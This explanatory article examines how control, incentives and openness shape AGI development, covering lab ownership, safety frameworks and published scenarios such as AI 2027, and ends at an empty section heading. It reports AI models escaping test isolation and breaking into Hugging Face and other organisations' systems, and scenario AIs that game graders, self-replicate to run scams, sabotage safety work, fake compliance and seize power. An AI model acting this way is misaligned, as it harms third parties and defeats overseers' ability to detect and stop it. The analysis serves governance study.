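# Control, incentives and openness in the development of AGI

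## Where control, incentives and openness act in a lab's work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several of the companies that train today's strongest AI models say they aim to build it, and people inside and outside these companies disagree about how to organize its development. Some trust companies that are legally bound to a mission. Others want open and competitive development, a public or international project, or binding limits on how fast capabilities advance. The disagreement is about who can decide (control), what the deciders stand to gain or lose (incentives), and how much of the work other people can see or use (openness).

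### The labs and their owners

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business at that date, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director of the business. OpenAI took a preliminary step towards a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

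Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their stock carries no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

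Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Meta is also listed and runs its lab in-house. Special shares have long given its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, most of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and is now in merger talks with Tesla. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Musk's share of SpaceX votes at 84%. Among the leading Chinese labs, the team behind the Qwen models belongs to Alibaba, a listed company, while DeepSeek is controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and is an offshoot of his hedge fund.

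OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company that can sell shares like any other, but its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty doesn't set how much weight each of these gets, so two honest boards could reach different decisions from the same facts.

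Sources disagree about how much a lab's corporate form matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's form could lead some investors to discount the stock, which would make sense only if they expected directors to give up some profit. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compared Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three end up putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict.

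### Control, incentives, openness

Control is the effective power of identifiable people or bodies to start, change or stop AI development. AI researchers also use the word for the practical ability to monitor, constrain or shut down a running system. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call this ability technical control and the first kind institutional control. Institutional control needs technical control, but technical control doesn't guarantee it. A lab may have a working off switch but nobody with the information, authority, independence and time to use it. A board may also have full authority to order a halt when the engineers no longer know what the system is doing.

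Rosenbacke and colleagues say people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and only if they are held accountable if they fail to. A safety researcher who can only write a memo doesn't have control in this sense, and neither does an outside auditor whose only remedy is to publish. In their account, companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators examine them and give warnings, governments regulate within their own borders, and no structure connects these groups.

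Incentives are the gains and losses, in money, status, security or law, that a decision-maker expects from going faster, slower or more safely. They can conflict with intentions. In September 2026 the heads of leading labs said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If they meant it, they wanted a slower pace but expected to lose by slowing down alone. Bodies that exist to restrain a company have incentives too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* gives the value of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025. OpenAI presents that stake as a link between the company's growth and the Foundation's resources for its mission. That link also means that slowing the company could cost the Foundation money.

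Openness is the degree to which a lab makes its weights, methods, capabilities, safety findings and decisions available to others. A lab can share any one of these while withholding the rest. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its maker may withhold the training data and code that other scientists would need to reproduce it. A lab can also publish its research without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it described its model GPT-3 in a long paper.

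Being transparent about risk is different from publishing capabilities. A lab can disclose who has the power to stop a project, what went wrong in a test or which danger threshold a model has crossed, without explaining how to build the model. The separation isn't perfect, since rivals can infer roughly how good a model is from a warning that it has become dangerous.

### One model, five decisions

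A lab planning its next model has to decide whether to start a training run, in which large numbers of chips adjust the model's weights for weeks or months. The model learns from large bodies of text and later from reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Managers can refuse to start the run, and so can a board that knows about it. Refusing is expensive because labs buy computing power years ahead and save little by leaving their chips idle. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and according to Lichtenberg it owes both sums however little it uses. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion of such commitments in all, against $131 billion on hand. Outsiders mostly learn about a run when the lab chooses to tell them.

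Labs do sometimes pause training. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned RL run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing overhead during development at 20% and expected longer release cycles. The pause is evidence that OpenAI can stop, but because the company chose, timed and announced it itself, it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a problem required a six-month pause. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It described full safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity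 is acceptably safe) as a goal the company was still working towards.

During development the lab also lets the model act in tests, for example by asking it to break into a simulated network. Evaluators can refuse to run such a test, or keep more safeguards on, but then they learn less about the worst the model could do. The tests can also do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts an incident in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, which had no say in the test.

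Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The delay matters as much as the breach, because for those two months the people with the authority to stop the tests didn't know what they had to stop. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

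If the tests go well enough, the lab's own staff start to use the model in their work, often before or without public release. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment, in which the company tests the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. Managers can withhold the model, but it also speeds up their own work and that of their researchers.

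In recursive self-improvement, AI does a growing share of a lab's research to produce the next, stronger AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, keeping a model away from the research staff would be more than a few weeks' inconvenience. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that AI may build AI faster than anyone can check the result. They regard the shortage of checking time as a choice that the race forces on labs, not a limit of science.

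Release is the decision outsiders see best, and it has the most formal rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its advice. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model at that level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the release.

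The company wrote that framework and can change it, but it also has legal duties that are outside its control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on thresholds of computing power.

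A lab that decides against releasing a model gives up revenue, perhaps while a rival sells something similar. Business partners also have a stake in the decision. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which take a fee and sell competing models. If a lab releases a model but runs it on servers it controls, it can still add filters or withdraw access later.

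Once a lab publishes a model's weights and others copy them, neither the lab nor a court can recall every copy, so anyone who wants to stop the release has to do it beforehand. The lab gives up exclusive use of the model and lets others remove its safeguards. In return, outside developers build on the model, and researchers can examine it without asking permission. Publishing a method is just as hard to undo, though a reader still needs chips, data and skill to turn it into a model. Outsiders can see what the lab has published but may never learn who inside the lab objected.

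### A deadline, a veto and a silent rival

In a hypothetical case involving all three factors, a lab has finished a model, but its testers want eight more weeks to investigate a worrying result. Investors will provide new money only if the lab releases the model this month. The board can veto the release. A rival is training a comparable model and has told nobody how far along it is.

Let H be the harm that the directors expect the extra testing to avert, F the loss if the funding falls through, L the loss from coming second, and p the chance that the rival ships during those eight weeks. If the directors simply compare costs, they should wait when

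H > F + pL.

Control determines who does this calculation. Without the veto, the managers would do it, perhaps with different values. Incentives set F and L. They also affect how much of H the deciders count, since much of the harm would fall on strangers. A public benefit corporation's duty is one attempt to make directors count it. Openness matters for p, which the board has to guess because the rival is silent.

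Suppose H is $5 billion, F is $2 billion and L is $10 billion. If the directors put p at 20%, waiting costs them $4 billion, which is less than H, so they use the veto. If they put p at 50%, waiting costs $7 billion and they allow the release, although the board has the same legal power in both cases.

More openness from the rival could make the board either more or less willing to use its veto. The board would risk little by waiting if it learned that the rival was a year from release, but a great deal if the rival was ready to ship. Openness about the testers' warning could change what the investors do. If they heard of it and extended their deadline, F would fall to zero, and the board could justify waiting even if it thought the rival had a 40% chance of shipping first.

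## How published AGI scenarios use the three factors

The example of the eight-week delay was a small scenario that set out a few facts and worked out what the directors would do. A full scenario specifies many more facts about control, incentives and openness, then gives a consistent account of how the following years could unfold. Its main use is to expose assumptions. A reader who rejects the ending can find the step they don't believe, which is hard with a bare forecast such as "AGI by 2030".

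Detail makes this possible, but it also makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland accepts this trade-off for the scenario he co-wrote. He and his colleagues wanted it to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

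### Building scenarios from yes-or-no settings

*The future of AI*, which the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations finished in April 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank wrote them so that policymakers could test their plans against several futures. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They dropped job loss, for example, because it mostly follows from how autonomous AI becomes.

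The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of the factors' possible settings and removing the inconsistent ones. Each of the nine factors was either true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

Three of the nine are enough to show the method. Automated research means that AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Rivalry means that the US and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other. A treaty means that at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on development. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out rivalry without automated research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't make AI a top security priority unless it was improving very fast. Applying that one rule leaves six of the eight combinations:

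| Automated research | US–China rivalry | Without a treaty | With a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | Yes | Discard | Discard |
| Yes | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Keep | Keep |

In the full set, the same rule removes 128 of the 512. The rule is a judgement about politics, since two governments could easily race for a technology that later disappoints them. None of the five scenarios includes such a race. The team also left out scenarios in which nobody misuses powerful open-weight models on a large scale. It considered these less useful to policymakers, but not unlikely, so the number of scenarios in which open models cause harm isn't evidence of how often they would.

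The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten scenarios and sent drafts to twenty experts from outside the AI industry. The team changed some of the results in response to the reviews. For instance, it had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added a tense standoff as a second possible ending. The team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

### Five futures with two endings each

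In *Plateau*, good training data runs short and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. FrontierAI, the fictional leading lab, bets on one last huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investment collapses but cheap AI tools keep spreading. If it succeeds, an open-weight company called OmniAI matches the result within months and publishes its weights. Outsiders remove the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

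In *Big AI*, agents are good enough to make five American companies dominant but not to run research by themselves. Investors push OmniAI to close its best models. The US then restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). In one ending, the restriction stops American releases, while a European company builds a competitive model. In the other, it also stops cloud providers from hosting such training runs abroad, which leaves Europe without an alternative, and the American companies can threaten to withdraw.

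In *Diplomacy*, a released agent named Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams. Governments start to fund joint safety research. The US and China later agree to block the release of more capable models, but not their development inside the labs. The scenario ends well if researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, because a treaty can then license a few companies. If they don't, the release ban prevents outside scientists from studying the models they are trying to make safe, and the rivalry resumes.

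*Arms race* begins with a secret partnership, known to only 200 people, between the US government and three labs. China merges its own companies into a state project and steals the weights of American models. In 2028 it proposes a pause on military AI, but the US refuses because it can't verify compliance. China then either invades Taiwan, which starts a war, or blockades it, which leads to a nuclear standoff and an uneasy truce with foreign monitors.

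The labs in *Take-off* automate their own research. Some FrontierAI staff suspect that the models only pretend to follow the rules, but executives dismiss the concern and the doubters' careers suffer. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations. In one ending the systems bring abundance, though people are no longer really in charge. In the other, most of the systems had only been pretending to follow the rules, and they seize power in 2032.

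### MIRI's four scenarios

The four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) are political arrangements rather than stories with dated events. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, use the scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. They openly favour one, an international halt.

*Light-Touch* resembles the present. Chief executives and boards direct development, companies race each other, and security is too weak to keep foreign states from stealing models. In the *US National Project*, the government takes increasingly direct control and tries to gain a decisive military advantage. To succeed, it has to stay ahead of China, avoid a war, keep control of the AI and stop its own leaders from abusing their power. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the legal and technical means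 to stop dangerous development everywhere, and eventually use them.

In *Threat of Sabotage*, the US and China each hold the other back by threatening to sabotage its AGI projects. This requires an unusual level of secrecy, in which a lab's security keeps terrorists out but still lets the rival government see what the lab is doing.

Barnett and Scher rate the *US National Project* high on the risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low on misuse. They rate *Light-Touch* high on loss of control and misuse. They rate the halt medium on lasting authoritarian rule and low on the other three risks.

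### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Unlike the Centre's team, they were trying to predict what would happen.

In AI 2027, managers at the fictional company OpenBrain focus on AI that speeds up AI research. In January 2027 they decide not to release their best model, Agent-2. Only the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. China steals its weights in February. OpenBrain doesn't tell the British government's testers about its next model. It had promised to show them models before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment.

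By September, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to make a year of algorithmic progress every week. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and asks the company to stop using it. DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, is two months behind, so OpenBrain has more to lose by waiting, as the board did when p was high in the eight-week case. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

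In AI 2027's race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to it, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Staff cut the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, outside researchers catch the copies contradicting each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The President restores that lead by using emergency industrial powers to close five rival American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

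### The scenarios compared

| Source | Scenario | Who controls development | What drives the pace | What is secret | What turns the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau | Competing companies | Investment, until data and money run short | The newest methods; older models are often open | Whether the last big training run works, then OmniAI's decision to publish weights |
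| Centre for Future Generations | Big AI | Five US companies | Revenue and investors | Frontier weights | Whether the US limit on open models reaches Europe |
| Centre for Future Generations | Diplomacy | Companies, later under government limits | Competition and AI-assisted research | The strongest internal models | The decision to block release only, then whether safety research succeeds |
| Centre for Future Generations | Arms race | The US and Chinese governments with their labs | Military rivalry | Both state projects | The US refusal of a pause, then China's choice of invasion or blockade |
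| Centre for Future Generations | Take-off | Two state-backed labs, then increasingly AI systems | Automated research | The best internal models | Executives' decision to press on, and the real goals of the AI |
| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt | Countries acting together | A common limit holds it down | Weights and dangerous methods, while states monitor chips | Whether countries can stop development in time |
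| Barnett and Scher | US National Project | The US government | A race for decisive advantage | Weights and algorithms | Whether leaders notice the danger and change course |
| Barnett and Scher | Light-Touch | Chief executives and boards | Commercial competition | Company research, poorly guarded | Whether governments step in |
| Barnett and Scher | Threat of Sabotage | Rival states, through threats | Fear of sabotage holds it down | Little that a rival state can't see | Whether each side can detect and stop the other in time |
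| AI 2027 | Race | OpenBrain and the committee, then AI systems | Automated research and fear of China | Agent-4, until the leak | The committee keeps Agent-4 in use |
| AI 2027 | Slowdown | A committee of executives and officials | Automated research, after a costly delay | Most of the merged project, though outside experts join | The committee votes to slow down |

### Shared mechanisms and borrowed assumptions

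*Take-off* and *AI 2027* both link secrecy to self-improvement, for much the same reason. Once AI can do most of a lab's research, the lab gains more by using its best model than by selling it. Serving customers uses chips that could run experiments, and a release needs safety work and gives rivals something to study. When FrontierAI publishes an open model in *Take-off* and calls it AGI, the model is already five months out of date. In *Big AI*, by contrast, research still needs people, so the companies put their effort into products.

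The scenarios also agree that power ends up in few hands, even when things go well. In *Diplomacy*'s better ending, a few licensed companies dominate the market. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, ten to twenty people must approve any change to the AI's goals. Some of them have thought about taking over the world, and the main check on them is that each can read the others' conversations with the AI. Barnett and Scher give none of their four scenarios a low rating for authoritarian lock-in.

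This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups borrowed from one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland sat on the Centre for Future Generations' expert panel, and the Centre's team also drew on an earlier Kokotajlo scenario and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power. Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027* on how soon AGI might arrive.

Several endings depend more on the scenario's assumptions than on anyone's decisions. The two endings of *Take-off* share the same history until 2030 and differ in whether the AI systems had been honest. In *Diplomacy*, a discovery about detecting deception separates the good ending from the bad one, so a government could copy every policy in the good ending and still get the bad one.

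The vote in *AI 2027* is a real decision, but slowing down works only because several other things go right: Agent-4 has already done most of the work needed to understand AI systems from the inside, the researchers extract that work, and the US has spare computing power to catch up with. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls only the race ending realistic and objects that the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". That criticism also depends on an assumption about how long it will take to learn to give AI reliable goals, which Barnett and Scher think may be decades. If it took two years, their high loss-of-control rating for a US national project would be hard to defend, though its high ratings for war and authoritarian rule could still be justified.

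### AI 2027 against the record to December 2026

The most important claims in *AI 2027* (the hidden model, the theft and the committee) are set in 2027, so nobody can check them yet. Its account of the labs' priorities has held up well. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as putting AI that improves AI at the centre of its business plan. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, lab revenue is ahead of the scenario's predictions. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain never chooses to pause training, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. The scenario also has no counterpart to the lab heads who said in September that the pace was too fast.

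The record on secrecy is mixed. In the story, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human hackers, and OpenBrain hides it. OpenAI announced comparable abilities in Astra four months before that point in the story, and prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. The public in the story learns of the danger from a leak, whereas OpenAI itself disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. But companies chose to reveal these incidents, so they can't show how much remains hidden. OpenAI has partly closed the loophole that kept the British testers uninformed, since its rules for the most dangerous models apply during development as well as before release.

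*AI 2027* has the Pentagon quietly expanding its work with the fictional company OpenBrain in late 2026. That direction looks right. A mid-2026 scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting a government AGI project, found growing national-security involvement but no formal project. Anthropic has since become a listed company rather than moving towards state ownership. The prediction about China has been less accurate. In the scenario, Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but in reality Alibaba still owns the Qwen team and Liang Wenfeng still controls DeepSeek.

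The authors have revised their dates several times. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to a year and a half later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gave an average of 75%, which they considered a worse guide. The AI Futures Project also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025.

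The story's leap from automated programming to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the 65% figure gives about 32 and 51 months, which matches the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The paper also predicts that growth in computing power and staff will slow, which would delay the leap further unless AI itself sped up the research.

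The forecasts then moved back towards their original dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimates slightly earlier again. By then the group had also called for a verified slowdown by the US and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

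Forecasters at FutureSearch reviewed the original model and expected superhuman coders to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had seemed far-fetched, but that many of its specific predictions now looked uncomfortably close to reality.

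## The case for companies bound to a mission

In several of the published scenarios, a few executives at the leading lab decide how things turn out. One response is to try to ensure that those executives are careful people and that their company's rules let them give up profit for safety. Anthropic's founders started the company on this reasoning. OpenAI committed itself to a version of this approach in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles.

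The argument has five premises:

1. Several organisations can build AGI, and they will carry on even if careful people stay out.
2. How dangerous AGI is depends on how its builders go about it.
3. A lab has to work at or near the frontier to understand the dangers and to influence anyone else.
4. A legal structure can keep a lab careful when care costs money.
5. A careful lab lowers the overall risk by more than it raises it by speeding up the field.

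If all five are true, careful people should build AGI and should preferably be in the lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the argument's best-known defender. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks of building AI are not fixed. For instance, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose and how well the developer tested them.

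In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei calls identifying the dangers "an empirical question" that requires building and studying powerful systems. OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its Charter, which calls policy and safety advocacy alone "insufficient". Dubach adds in *Two Anthropics* that frontier status helps a lab hire the best safety researchers and gives it credibility with policymakers.

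The legal premise relies on bodies such as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board and the foundation that appoints OpenAI's. These bodies may be less independent than they sound. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

The last premise depends on whether a careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the careful lab, whoever builds AGI first runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. The careful lab would run a 10% risk, has an even chance of being first, and sets an example that lowers its rivals' risk to 18%. The average risk falls to 14%. But a new competitor also speeds up the race, leaving every lab less time for safety work. If the lost time adds 3 percentage points, the total is 17% and the lab was right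 to enter, but if it adds 7, the total is 21% and the lab has made things worse.

In this example, five of the six points gained come from the chance that the careful lab gets there first. If that chance were only 10%, the gain would shrink to 2.8 points, 1.8 of which would come from the lab's influence on rivals. So the case for a lab that doesn't expect to get there first rests mainly on that influence.

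### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. A company that sincerely holds this mission has little reason to compete with a trustworthy rival that is about to build AGI first. It also has a reason to stop competing, because a close race could leave no time for precautions.

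OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the terms case by case, though a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the example of the eight-week delay, the directors had to weigh L, the loss from coming second. A lab that would really rather help the winner than beat it has a small L, so it can more easily accept a delay. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise to help, together with the company's cap on shareholders' returns at the time, as a way to align its incentives with a good outcome.

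The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival is value-aligned. Presumably OpenAI's leaders would, and they would have a lot to lose by saying yes. It also doesn't specify what assistance means, which could be anything from advice to handing over staff and chips. The promise works best when one project is clearly ahead. If several labs are about level, each can believe it is the safety-conscious project the others should help. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition.

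It isn't clear that the promise still stands. In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), set out five new principles that don't include it. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website in June. Altman did write that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI would pause alongside its rivals instead of dropping out in favour of one of them.

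In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. That view is hard to reconcile with wanting the two leading projects to merge. OpenAI's mission has also changed. Gioino (2026) found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company had dropped the word "safely" from it.

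### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei emphasizes setting an example more than winning. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes other labs to adopt it. He insists that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

When a company bound to a mission develops a safety method, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and publishes it, rivals can copy it without paying for the research. If they don't, recruits may push them to. Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers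 and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent safety frameworks before he joined Anthropic, expects governments to act where market pressure is not enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he observes that regulators find it much easier to require something labs already do than something nobody has tried. A practice that one lab adopts voluntarily can therefore become the legal minimum for all of them.

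This process favours practices that are cheap and easy to see. Karnofsky openly accepts the limit to cheap practices. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists developing cheap, practical measures that others might adopt as one way a frontier company can reduce risk. The limit to visible practices is harder to get around. A job candidate can read two labs' published policies but can't easily compare how well the labs monitor their unreleased models.

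Customers probably push companies toward safety less than recruits do. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big businesses. But a business mainly needs a model that is reliable and protects its data. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

### What spread between labs, and why

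The best example of a practice that spread is the safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and hoped it would be a prototype for other companies. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Anthropic (2026), some companies have also introduced filters much like its own against biological weapons.

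A newer example is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. By November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry.

It is harder to tell whether competition for talent caused any of this. The first copies appeared before the laws on safety frameworks, so those laws can't explain them. But governments were already applying pressure. Britain asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. In May 2024, days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own.

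The labs may not even have got the idea from Anthropic. Karnofsky recalls working with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023. In Dubach's summary of Anthropic's strategy, rivals copy practices they have seen work. Government pressure on all the labs at once could have produced similar frameworks without such copying.

The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account, in which he doesn't name the practice or the companies that changed. His account is plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the dates fit at least as well with labs responding to the governments' requests. Anthropic probably made the frameworks spread sooner by providing a worked example, while publicity and the prospect of regulation gave other labs reasons to copy it. Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed in The Singju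 Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that other companies had often followed Anthropic but "Not always", and that Anthropic sometimes followed them. The company has since promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Commitments that require sacrifice have held up less well. Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took this as a promise to pause even if nobody else did. Williams and Freund point out that there was always an escape clause, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment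 altogether.

Anthropic explained the change in an unusually frank review of its strategy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Governments moved slowly, and Anthropic concluded that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards.

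Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop while its rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is a serious problem for any mission-bound company, because staff have a reason to misjudge whether a promise applies when keeping it would badly hurt the company.

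Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. A defender replied that the policy's success had always depended on it becoming regulation, which now looked very unlikely. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision and later saw it more favourably, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Companies would then be copying each other in lowering standards, as they did in adopting the frameworks.

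### Whether careful labs add to the race

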